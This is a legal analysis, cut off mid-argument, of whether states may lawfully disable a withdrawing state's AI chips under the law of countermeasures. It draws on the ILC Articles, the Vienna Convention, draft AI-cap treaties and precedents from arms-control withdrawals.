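# Lawful withdrawal from an AI treaty and the use of countermeasures to disable chips

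## The treaty, the exit clause and the law of countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would ordinarily break international law, but that the law excuses because a state takes it in response to another state's illegal act, to bring that state back into compliance. States have taken countermeasures since the 1800s, including in disputes over air routes and the damming of the Danube. AI may give countermeasures a new use. Researchers have drafted treaties that would cap the training of powerful AI systems, and some of them have also proposed AI chips that a foreign government could switch off.

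Suppose an AI treaty caps the computing power that any party may use to train a single system. One party gives the twelve months' notice of withdrawal that the treaty's exit clause requires, and in month 14 it starts a training run above the cap. A state still in the treaty is able to disable the chips from abroad. It may do so as a countermeasure only if the departing state has acted illegally, and the departing state appears not to have done so. It used a right that the treaty gave every party, and by month 14 the cap no longer bound it. Lawyers could dispute that conclusion in several ways, most of which depend on rules much older than AI.

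### Wrongful acts and the responses to them

The main rules are in the ILC Articles, which the International Law Commission adopted in 2001 and the Centre for International Law reproduces in *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Commission is a body of 34 experts that the UN General Assembly set up to codify and develop international law. The Articles set out when a state has broken an international obligation on any subject, and what other states may then do about it. The content of the obligations, such as arms control or trade rules, is left to the treaties concerned.

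Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it, whether an action or an omission, breaches one of its international obligations. Companies do much of the world's AI training, and a private laboratory's training run is not automatically attributable to its government. A treaty can address this by obliging each party to prevent such runs on its territory. A government that lets one go ahead then commits the breach itself, by omission.

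Under Article 13, an act breaches an obligation only if the obligation bound the state when the act occurred. Whether a training run breaches the treaty therefore depends largely on when the state announced its withdrawal, when the withdrawal took effect and when the run began. Article 12 covers breaches of both treaties and customary law, so a state that is no longer bound by the treaty might still commit a wrongful act by breaking another rule.

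A wrongdoer must stop a wrongful act that is continuing (cessation) and make good the injury it caused (reparation). Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or giving what the Articles call satisfaction, such as acknowledging the breach or apologizing. For an illegal training run, cessation would mean halting the run. Reparation is less clear, but it might include deleting the trained model, since deletion comes closest to restoring the situation before the run.

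Only an injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures. Under Article 42, a state is injured if the wrongdoer owed the obligation to it individually. If the wrongdoer owed the obligation to a group, a member is injured if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of all the other members with respect to further performance of the obligation. Lawyers usually cite disarmament treaties as an example of the last case, because each party holds back only if the others do. A cap on AI training has the same structure, so a breach would probably injure all the other parties.

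Retorsion, the milder alternative, is unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation and therefore needs no excuse. The Commission's commentary on the chapter *Countermeasures* lists embargoes, limits on diplomatic relations and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. A state that stopped voluntary sales of AI chips to a neighbour would be engaging in retorsion, and could do so even if the neighbour had done nothing unlawful. Switching off chips that the neighbour already owns looks more intrusive, though some argue that certain forms of it would break no obligation either.

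Treaty law also allows a response that is easy to confuse with a countermeasure. Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can suspend or terminate a treaty because another party has materially breached it. This changes the obligations themselves, whereas a countermeasure leaves the obligation in force and excuses a state's temporary failure to perform it.

Seven of the ILC Articles govern that excuse.

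| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 22 | Excuses an act that breaks an obligation to another state, so far as the act is a lawful countermeasure against that state |
| 49 | Confines the purpose to inducing the wrongdoer to meet its duties of cessation and reparation, and the means to a temporary non-performance that, as far as possible, allows performance to resume |
| 50 | Puts some obligations out of reach, among them the ban on force, fundamental human rights and diplomatic inviolability |
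| 51 | Requires a response commensurate with the injury, given the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question |
| 52 | Requires a demand to comply, then notice and an offer to negotiate, with an exception for urgent measures; bars countermeasures once the wrongful act has ceased and a court with binding powers has the dispute |
| 53 | Ends the countermeasure as soon as the wrongdoer has complied |
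| 54 | Leaves open what states other than the injured state may lawfully do |

A state that relies on these rules does so at its own risk. Under the Commission's objective standard, the wrongful act must actually have occurred, and a sincere belief that it did is not enough. If a remaining state disabled the chips and a tribunal later found that neither the withdrawal nor the training run was wrongful, the remaining state would itself have acted wrongfully and would owe reparation for the lost computing time. Good faith might at most reduce its responsibility.

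### How much of this binds states

The ILC Articles count as evidence of customary international law, the binding rules that states follow in practice and accept as law. The Articles are not a treaty and do not themselves bind states. The General Assembly took note of them in December 2001 and commended them to governments, but it has never turned them into a convention.

The evidence on the central points is strong. The International Court of Justice drew on the Commission's draft in 1997, when it judged a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, and a World Trade Organization panel cited Article 49 in a 2005 case about Mexican taxes on soft drinks. Chatham House, the London policy institute, concluded in a study of countermeasures in cyberspace that there is little debate about an injured state's right to take them. Some developing countries objected while the Commission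 was drafting because they feared that countermeasures would favour powerful states over weak ones. A few, such as Brazil and Uruguay, denied that the right existed, but the rest objected on policy grounds.

The conditions on countermeasures are less settled. During the drafting, the United States said that the conditions other than necessity and proportionality were "far from clear" and had no support in customary law, and Singapore wanted some of them left out. As Chatham House reads the record, most states accept that a state must first demand compliance, although the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica would waive this requirement for urgent responses to cyber operations. There is less support for a duty to give notice and offer negotiations beforehand, which several states have consistently rejected as a strict obligation.

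None of this doubt applies to the requirement of a prior wrongful act. The Commission calls it a "fundamental prerequisite" and traces it to a 1930 conference at The Hague, where every state that replied on the point thought it indispensable. A government that wanted to disable a rival's chips could therefore argue with some hope of success that it did not have to announce the measure beforehand, but it could not plausibly argue that it could act without a prior wrong.

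Article 55 also lets states replace the general rules with special rules of their own, so an AI treaty could forbid countermeasures altogether, require disputes to go to a tribunal first, or authorise particular responses in advance.

### The draft treaties and the way out of them

No treaty that caps AI training was in force in early December 2026. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have agreed on talks. Their September summit in Washington produced a channel for AI-related incidents and a November date for a dialogue on AI, but no major breakthroughs, the Associated Press reported (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans should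 stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side had explained how (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). At the United Nations in September, world leaders called for pacing and coordination. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, welcomed the call and asked for practical solutions (*Statement*, 2026).

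Treaty texts have so far come from researchers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and adds one for a conditional treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals that set out verification or enforcement in detail.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest treaty text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The MIRI draft puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition and bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer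 performs in training a system). By the paper's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and parties may not keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities.

Paragraph 1 of Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. Paragraph 2, the exit clause, lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. As worded, the paragraph leaves that decision to the withdrawing state and does not require it to give reasons, but the state must give the coalition's technical body 12 months' notice. The formula comes from older arms control treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires only 90 days. An online version of the same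 clause, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, differs mainly in the name of the body that receives the notice. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls many of the draft's numbers best guesses that need further study.

Paragraphs 3 and 4 appear to go further than any exit clause in earlier treaties. Paragraph 3 requires a withdrawing state to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable before it leaves. Paragraph 4 keeps the state exposed afterwards to the draft's "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes. A state that honoured paragraph 3 would have few chips left to disable, so the question of countermeasures matters most under a treaty with the ordinary exit clause alone. Negotiators may well end up with such a treaty, because the extra paragraphs would require states to give up in advance much of the benefit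 of withdrawing.

An earlier draft, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), keeps to the ordinary exit clause. It also sets the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP and allows withdrawal on the same ground. A withdrawing state must give six months' notice, counted from the day the UN Secretary-General receives it, and the notice must state the extraordinary events on which the state relies. This addition lets the remaining states examine and dispute those claims. The draft does not say who would decide such a dispute, and leaves the parties to settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means.

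*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a July paper on how such agreements should loosen and end, recommends a much shorter notice period of four months. Finke considers a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The parties need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so four months is the longest notice period that still lets them stay ahead. This is at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier survey, which makes it short but not unusual.

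Finke wants four months so that parties can leave before an outsider overtakes them, while Scher and colleagues want twelve so that there is enough time to take a departing party's chips away. A government will favour the shorter period if it fears being trapped and the longer one if it fears being left behind by a defector. This suggests that the same government could argue for either, depending on whom it expects to leave.

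Finke's paper also sets aside two matters that together make up very nearly the case described at the start. It assumes that the parties cannot halt one another's AI development by remote control, and it does not address what should happen when the others regard a withdrawal as inconsistent with the treaty, though it mentions North Korea's disputed exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning.

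### How a state could disable chips abroad

In one basic design, a chip runs only while it holds a valid approval, which a foreign authority must keep renewing. In the other, the chip runs indefinitely unless someone sends it a command to stop. Scher and colleagues mention both as ways to discourage withdrawal, in the form of hardware locks that need several parties' continuing consent and mutual kill switches with which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include kill switches, three include licences that work without a network connection, and two include neither.

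*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a licensing design in which small security blocks on the chip hold a usage allowance that shrinks with each authorised computation. To top it up, the owner needs a new licence digitally signed by the licensing authority. The chip generates a new random number for each exchange, so that the owner cannot reuse an old licence, and checks the signature against a key permanently fixed in its circuits. If no valid licence arrives, the blocks cut off logic that the chip needs to run. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than one per cent of an H100. Spreading the control over so many blocks makes it hard to remove, although each block is physically exposed to an owner with good laboratory equipment.

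With licences, the remaining state can disable the chips by doing nothing, and they stop when the allowance runs out, perhaps weeks later. A stop command takes effect immediately, but the state has to send it to a machine on foreign soil.

Neither option exists at the necessary scale. Ansari says this sort of on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to include it. If a treaty were signed tomorrow, its parties would therefore have to wait years before they could disable chips this way, and older chips would never have the mechanism.

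### One example in three versions

A single example makes the legal positions easier to compare. In this example, the treaty has the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP and only the first two paragraphs of that draft's Article XV, so a party may leave for extraordinary events on 12 months' notice. The withdrawing state has chips equal to 100,000 H100s on its territory. One of the remaining states can still disable them after the withdrawal. Months count from the day the withdrawing state announces its exit.

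The stock of 100,000 chips is significant but not enormous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so this would be about half of one per cent of the total. By their conversion, a site with 100,000 H100s would draw around 100 megawatts. That is ten times the level above which satellites reliably spot a data centre, so the remaining states would know where the chips were.

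They would have little time, however. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs commonly achieve about 40 per cent of that peak. The whole stock would then manage 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so the withdrawing state would pass the limit of 10^24 operations about seven hours (25,000 seconds) after starting a run that used every chip.

The three versions differ only in how the state leaves and when it starts the run:

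- Version A: the withdrawing state gives notice, keeps to the limit for the full 12 months, and starts a run above it in month 14.
- Version B: it gives the same notice but starts the run in month 8, four months before its exit takes effect.
- Version C: it declares that it is leaving with immediate effect, and starts the run one month later.

Version B is the simplest case legally, because the treaty still bound the withdrawing state on the day of the run, as Article 13 of the ILC Articles requires for a breach. In Version A the run breaches no treaty obligation, so a countermeasure would have to respond to some other wrongful act. Version C depends on whether a state can end its obligations by announcement when the treaty requires a year's notice. If it cannot, the run is a breach, as in Version B.

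These results depend on the notice period the negotiators choose. With the six months in the 2023 draft, or the four that Finke recommends, the exit would have taken effect by month 8, so the run in Version B, like the run in Version A, would not breach the treaty.

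## The view that a lawful exit leaves nothing to answer

On the strictest view of the law, the remaining states may not take countermeasures in Version A because the withdrawing state has done nothing wrong. The argument has four steps, two from the law of treaties and two from the law of state responsibility.

### From the exit notice to Article 49

The exit must first be valid. Under Article 42 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state can withdraw from a treaty only as the treaty or the Convention allows, and Article 54 allows any withdrawal that conforms to the treaty's own provisions. In Version A, the withdrawing state decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, gave notice and waited 12 months. The exit clause requires nothing more, so the other parties do not have to consent. Article 65 lets other parties object when a state relies on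 a ground found in the Convention itself, such as a fundamental change of circumstances, and all of them must then seek a settlement. As worded, it does not cover withdrawal under a treaty's own provisions, which Article 67 lists separately. A remaining state could protest in month 2, but its protest would not delay the exit.

Once the exit takes effect, Article 70(1)(a) releases the withdrawing state "from any obligation further to perform the treaty". Paragraph 1 covers the end of a whole treaty, and paragraph 2 applies the same rule between a single withdrawing state and each of the other parties. Claims over earlier breaches survive under Article 70(1)(b), but Version A contains no earlier breach. The parties can change this default release in the treaty, as the MIRI draft does. The treaty in the example leaves it unchanged, so from the end of month 12 the withdrawing state no longer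 owes anyone a duty to cap training.

The third step is Article 13 of the ILC Articles, under which an act breaches an obligation only if the obligation bound the state at the time. The Commission's commentary, which appears in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), illustrates the rule with claims that a British-American commission decided in the 1850s. British authorities had seized American slave ships and freed the slaves aboard. The umpire held Britain liable for the earlier seizures, made while the law still permitted the slave trade, but not for the later ones, made after the trade had become illegal. In the same way, a training run that would breach the treaty in month 8 would not breach it in month 14.

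The commentary calls Article 13 an important guarantee for states, since it protects them from claims based on obligations that did not bind them when they acted. A state may agree to pay for damage from conduct that was lawful at the time, but the commentary describes such cases as rare. The ILC Articles also leave it to the law of treaties to decide whether an obligation is still in force, so a lawyer for the remaining states cannot use the law of responsibility to revive the cap.

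Finally, Article 49(1) permits countermeasures only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act. Responsibility "results exclusively from a wrongful act contrary to international law", according to the general commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). Under the commentary, a state must sometimes pay for damage that its lawful conduct has caused, but only if some other rule requires payment, and the wrongful act would then be the failure to pay. The month-14 run might be extremely dangerous to other countries, but the danger alone does not make the withdrawing state responsible.

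Article 49(1) creates a second difficulty for the remaining states. It requires a countermeasure to aim at cessation or reparation, and in Version A there is no breach to stop and no legal injury to repair. The remaining states could only be trying to make the withdrawing state obey a treaty it has left, and Article 49 does not permit that aim.

### Acting on a mistaken belief

Under the Commission's objective standard, an honest belief that the exit was invalid would not excuse a government that disabled the chips. In the words of the commentary to Article 49, a state acts "at its peril" if it misjudges whether the other state's act was wrongful.

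In 1978 an arbitral tribunal ruled on a dispute between France and the United States over air services. France had refused to let Pan Am change aircraft in London on its flights from the US west coast to Paris, and the United States had threatened to block Air France's flights to that coast. The tribunal remarked that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States". The Commission rejects the reading that a state may therefore act on its own opinion of the law, which the remark could support if read alone. It points out that the tribunal went on to find that France had in fact broken the air services agreement, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a mistaken belief would have been enough to justify countermeasures.

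Mexico relied on the generous reading some thirty years later, in *Corn Products International v. Mexico*. It had taxed soft drinks containing high fructose corn syrup, which competes directly with cane sugar (Whitsitt, 2009, *Tribunal rejects the Defense of Countermeasures*). An American producer claimed compensation under the North American Free Trade Agreement. Mexico replied that the tax was a countermeasure, because the United States had illegally kept out Mexican sugar and then obstructed the procedure for settling the dispute.

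The tribunal could not decide whether this was true, because it had no jurisdiction over the United States. Mexico argued that it did not need to prove an American breach, and that it was enough to have genuinely believed it had a reasonable prospect of proving one before a competent tribunal. The tribunal disagreed in its 2008 decision. It called a prior violation "an absolute precondition of the right to take countermeasures", and held that the state relying on the defence had to establish it.

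The tribunal did not strictly need this part of its decision, because it had already held that a countermeasure against the United States could not defeat the investor's own rights, which was enough to reject the defence. A later tribunal could therefore give the passage less weight, but it would still have to explain why it was departing from the Commission's commentary and the International Court of Justice, both of which require a previous wrongful act.

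If the owner of the disabled chips brought a claim, the remaining state would have to prove that the withdrawing state had acted illegally. The tribunal might have no power to decide that question, as happened to Mexico, and the remaining state's defence would then fail even if it was right about the exit. Waiting for another court to decide may not help either. The *Corn Products* tribunal refused to pause its proceedings to wait for a ruling on the American conduct, and more than a year after the hearings there was still no ruling.

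### Acting before the breach

The remaining states would have a year's warning in Version A. If they could see the withdrawing state preparing a large run, they might prefer to disable its chips in month 11, while the chips are idle, rather than wait until month 14 and have only seven hours to respond.

Under the law of countermeasures, a state may not act in anticipation of a wrongful act, which must objectively have occurred, according to Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024). The one narrow qualification concerns cyber operations that consist of many small attacks in quick succession, such as a flood of requests from many computers that overwhelms a website. The victim might be entitled to treat the attacks as one continuing wrongful act and respond to the next before it arrives, depending on such things as whether the same state is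 behind them and how closely they are connected in time and cause.

The qualification could help the remaining states if the withdrawing state had already begun a series of illegal runs during the notice period, but not in Version A, where there is no earlier illegal run for a later one to continue. Ordinarily, a state that responds too soon could have acted lawfully by waiting for the breach. In Version A the breach never comes, because the treaty stops binding the withdrawing state before the run begins.

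The need for speed does not relax the rule. Finland has pointed out that states should normally take countermeasures while the wrongful act continues, but may be able to identify who carried out a cyber operation only after it ends. Chatham House acknowledges the concern but still considers attribution indispensable before any countermeasure. The same difficulty would arise in Version B, where the run is plainly illegal. If the treaty prohibits only runs above 10^24 FLOP, the breach arguably occurs only when the run passes that figure, and by then the withdrawing state has already done what the treaty was supposed to prevent.

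Negotiators can reduce this problem by also prohibiting earlier steps. The MIRI draft requires approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, which the 100,000 chips would pass in about four minutes. An unapproved run would therefore become illegal almost immediately, and the remaining states could respond before most of the training had happened. Moving chips out of monitored facilities could be an even earlier breach. But these rules would help only during the notice period, because they lapse for the withdrawing state along with the cap.

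Treaty law comes closer to allowing an early response. Article 60(3) of the Vienna Convention counts repudiation of a treaty as a material breach, unless the Convention permits it. A state repudiates a treaty when it declares that it will no longer be bound, so the other parties may be able to react before that state starts any prohibited run. An exit that follows the exit clause is not a repudiation in this sense, because Article 54 permits it. The announcement in Version C is much more likely to count as one, because it ignores the notice period.

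Even a clear repudiation would only allow the remaining states to suspend or end the treaty. That would free them from the cap, but would not authorise them to interfere with another state's chips. This may suit a government that wants to catch up with the withdrawing state, but it does little for one that wants nobody to do the training.

### What states did when others left

States have left several arms control treaties through their exit clauses, and the other parties' reactions are some evidence of how governments understand the law. If governments believed a lawful exit could justify countermeasures, some would probably have said so.

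The closest parallel to Version A is the American exit from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Its exit clause used the same "extraordinary events" formula and required six months' notice. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 so that it could build defences the treaty prohibited, which it said it needed against terrorists and hostile states that might acquire missiles. The exit took effect on 13 June 2002, and two days later the United States broke ground in Alaska on silos for interceptor missiles.

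President Putin called the decision a mistake but acknowledged that the treaty allowed a party to withdraw in exceptional circumstances. On 14 June 2002 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its interim duties under START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. START II had never entered into force, and the Russian parliament had tied it to the continuation of the missile defence treaty. Russia was therefore claiming that it no longer had an obligation, whereas a countermeasure would have left the obligation in force. Russia also continued to carry out the earlier START I treaty, which it might have suspended if it had thought it was entitled to take countermeasures.

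The US withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, followed a similar pattern. The United States gave notice in May 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights, and left in November. Several European governments expressed regret. Russia wanted guarantees that the remaining parties would not pass their flight data to the United States. When it did not get them, it also gave notice, and left in December 2021. Neither Russia nor any other party appears to have claimed a right to take countermeasures against the United States in either case.

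The most recent exits are from the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice between June and August 2025. Under the convention's Article 20, a withdrawing state must fully explain its reasons and wait six months. The five states cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, as the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) reports, and chose to leave while they could still do so lawfully. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) says that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing mines after they left.

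Many governments and campaigners strongly disapproved of the withdrawals. Tomiko Ichikawa, the Japanese diplomat who presided over the parties' annual meeting, expressed "deep regret" at the first withdrawals in the convention's history and confirmed that they would take effect after six months (*Statement by the 22MSP President*, 2025). Canada regretted them too, but blamed Russia. In December 2025 the parties recorded their "regret" in the meeting's final report and described the exits as a setback. Abramson notes that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this wording too weak. In these reactions, no one claimed that the exits were illegal or that other parties could respond with countermeasures. The mine-clearance charity MAG, which opposed the withdrawals, said on the day the first three took effect that the Baltic states were "no longer legally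 bound", and asked them to follow the convention's norms anyway.

Ukraine, by contrast, could not withdraw in the ordinary way, because under the Ottawa Convention a party's exit cannot take effect while that party is at war. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the convention. Its notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025), relied on the Vienna Convention. ICDS interprets this as an appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances, and finds that argument hard to sustain because the parties wrote the Ottawa Convention to restrain the use of mines in war. Human Rights Watch (2025) rejects Ukraine's position.

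Here other parties did object on legal grounds. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among those that filed formal objections with the UN Secretary-General, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, and the December meeting declared that the convention does not allow suspension. So within a few months, the same group of states had expressed regret at a departure through the exit clause but found that an attempt to stop performing without such a clause was not permitted. This is probably the best evidence from practice for the strict view, because it shows governments treating the two as legally different.

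The absence of countermeasure claims is weaker evidence, because the states that objected to Ukraine's suspension do not appear to have claimed a right to countermeasures either, even though they thought Ukraine was violating the convention. Their silence about the five exits may therefore reflect sympathy for countries threatened by Russia, or the lack of a useful measure to take, as much as a view of the law. Landmines are also an imperfect comparison, since a mine in Poland poses little danger to New Zealand, while a dangerous AI system might threaten every party. The missile defence case does not have this weakness, because Russia had a direct security interest in the American exit. It had strong reasons to contest the exit but did not claim that it was unlawful.

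### Leaving in order to race

Many people will find the result in Version A hard to accept. The withdrawing state could benefit from everyone else's restraint for years, quietly prepare for a large run, and then leave when compliance finally required a sacrifice. Opponents of the landmine withdrawals made a similar complaint. Mines Action Canada (2025) quotes Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, who called it "remarkably bad faith" to abandon the convention when conflict might be approaching. Like a treaty on conduct in war that states keep only in peacetime, a cap on AI training is of little use if states keep it only until they want to exceed it.

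Defenders of the strict view can reply that the parties bargained for the exit, since they could have left out the withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no such clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state must give at least 12 months' notice. Negotiators who include a clause therefore choose to make leaving easier. They usually include one because some governments would refuse to join a treaty on a matter of national survival if they could not leave it. Those governments could not safely use the exit they were promised if the remaining states could disable their chips for leaving.

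The parties could also have restricted the exit. The Ottawa Convention's wartime rule blocks withdrawal when a government is most tempted to use mines. An AI treaty could bar an exit from taking effect while the withdrawing state holds chips outside monitored facilities, or require the state to surrender its chips first, as the MIRI draft does. When negotiators have considered such terms and left them out, it is hard to argue that the law of countermeasures should supply them afterwards.

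I find this reply persuasive as an account of what the parties agreed, but it holds only if the state met the conditions of the exit clause. A government that leaves simply to get ahead may not be responding to any "extraordinary events", so its exit could be unlawful.

The remaining states also have lawful ways to respond. They can use the notice period to negotiate, because Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice any time before it takes effect. They can also threaten retorsion, such as ending voluntary chip sales and research cooperation, as far as their trade agreements allow. Such threats might well change a government's mind in month 3, when it still has much to lose. By month 14 they are much less effective, because an export ban does not affect chips already in the country.

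The most serious threat to the withdrawing state may be that the other parties will leave too. It has about half of one per cent of the world's frontier AI chips and could easily lose an open race against states that hold far more, so it has a strong reason to stay in the treaty. But the other parties could carry out the threat only by abandoning the cap themselves, a poor outcome for any government that joined because it thought the training was too dangerous for anyone to do.

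## The view that earlier breaches and surviving duties can still be enforced

The strict view settles Version A because the withdrawing state did not breach the treaty before it left. A state that breached the treaty before withdrawing is in a weaker position. Withdrawal ends its duty to perform the treaty, but the other parties keep any claims they already have, and every obligation still applies during the notice period. On this second view, the remaining states can take countermeasures after a state leaves for breaches it committed before leaving.

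### Responsibility for breaches before the exit

Under Article 70(1)(b) of the Vienna Convention, the end of a treaty does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that the parties created by carrying out the treaty beforehand. The arbitrators in the *Rainbow Warrior* case, described below, applied this rule to claims for breach, although the wording fits a little awkwardly because a breach is a failure to carry out the treaty. If the rule did not cover breaches, a government could violate a treaty, give notice and escape all liability a few months later.

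The UN Security Council took the same position on nuclear weapons in resolution 1887, which it adopted unanimously in September 2009. Paragraph 17 affirms that a state "remains responsible under international law" for violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that it committed before withdrawing (full text in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts*, 2009). The word "affirms" suggests that the Council was describing existing law. The United States and China, the two governments most likely to lead an AI treaty, both voted in favour, so they have already accepted the principle for nuclear weapons.

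The resolution offers less guidance on what other states may do about such violations. The Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, and noted that the NPT parties were still discussing how they might respond together. It did not mention countermeasures. It also did not claim that a state is responsible under the NPT for what it does after leaving, so the resolution does not help the remaining states in Version A.

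The White House presented these paragraphs as new provisions to deter withdrawal, and several Western governments have pursued the same aim at the NPT's review conferences, held roughly every five years. Eleven states, including Australia, Canada and Sweden, listed "discouraging withdrawal" among their priorities in the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024). Resistance has come mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that includes Iran. Its members object to new conditions on withdrawal, which they regard as an attempt to rewrite the treaty's exit clause. They have objected less to holding states responsible for earlier violations.

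The 2010 conference's final document noted that many states considered a withdrawing party still responsible for earlier violations, but also that views differed on how the exit clause relates to other international law. The parties have not agreed on a final document since. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to fail, largely because of a sentence about Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

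Iran may soon test this principle. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that a member of Iran's parliament introduced a bill to leave the treaty in March 2026, a month after the United States and Israel began attacking the country. On 23 November the foreign ministry said that Iran was still a party and had not decided whether to leave, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). To leave, Iran would have to give three months' notice and state the "extraordinary events" behind its decision. Other parties could still demand reparation for any violation from before the exit, but whether Iran has committed one is seriously disputed. In June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that it could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, according to JURIST's *The Non-Proliferation Regime in Peril* (2025). Iran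 suspended inspectors' access the following month. The IAEA puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, at about 440 kilograms, and inspectors cannot confirm where much of it is, according to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026). If Iran left, its duty under the NPT to accept inspections would end, so other parties would find it much harder to demand that inspections resume.

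### A training run during the notice period

In Version B the withdrawing state starts its run in month 8, while the cap still binds it. About seven hours later the run passes the limit of 10^24 operations, and the state is plainly in breach. If the run used every chip until the exit took effect four months later, it would reach about 4 × 10^26 operations, roughly 400 times the limit.

During those four months the remaining states can demand that the withdrawing state halt the run and repair the harm. If it refuses, they have the prior wrongful act that Version A lacks, and disabling the chips would stop the run immediately. The measure would still have to meet the conditions on size and procedure that apply to every countermeasure.

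How long the breach lasts depends on what the treaty prohibits. A training run that continues above the cap is probably a continuing breach. The breach ends when the run does, even though the model still exists, because Article 14 of the ILC Articles distinguishes an act that continues from an act whose effects continue. Negotiators could close this gap by also prohibiting parties from keeping or using a model trained above the cap. The state would then be in breach for as long as it kept the model, until its withdrawal took effect.

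After that date, the same run on the same chips breaks no treaty obligation. A government could therefore wait until the last week of its notice period to start the run. One week on all 100,000 chips would take the run to about 24 times the limit, and the remaining states would have only a few days to demand that it stop.

### The *Rainbow Warrior* case

The leading decision on what a state can claim after an obligation has ended is the France-New Zealand Arbitration Tribunal's *Rainbow Warrior (New Zealand v. France)* (1990). The case arose after French agents bombed and sank the Rainbow Warrior, a Greenpeace ship, in a New Zealand harbour in July 1985, killing a crew member. According to the summary of the decision, two of the agents, Major Mafart and Captain Prieur, pleaded guilty to manslaughter, and a New Zealand court sentenced them to ten years in prison.

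France wanted the two officers released. The UN Secretary-General ruled on the dispute in July 1986, and the two governments put his ruling into a binding agreement. The agreement required France to apologise, pay 7 million US dollars and keep the officers at its military base on the remote Pacific island of Hao for at least three years. They could leave earlier only if both governments consented.

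Neither stayed that long. France flew Mafart to Paris for medical treatment in December 1987, after just under 17 months. Prieur left in May 1988, after about 21 months, because her father was dying. New Zealand had not consented to either departure, and France never sent the officers back. A majority of the three arbitrators excused Mafart's removal because of the medical emergency. But the tribunal found that France had breached the agreement by failing to return him, removing Prieur, and failing to return her.

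New Zealand asked the tribunal to order both officers back to Hao for the rest of their three years. It argued that the full three years had to be spent on the island, so the officers' time in Paris should not count. France replied that no rule of international law lengthens an obligation because a state has broken it. The majority agreed with France that the period had run without interruption from 22 July 1986 and had ended on 22 July 1989, nine months before the award. It reasoned that France's breach had been continuous, which was possible only if the obligation had been running the whole time. One arbitrator, Sir Kenneth Keith, disagreed with the majority on how long the obligation lasted.

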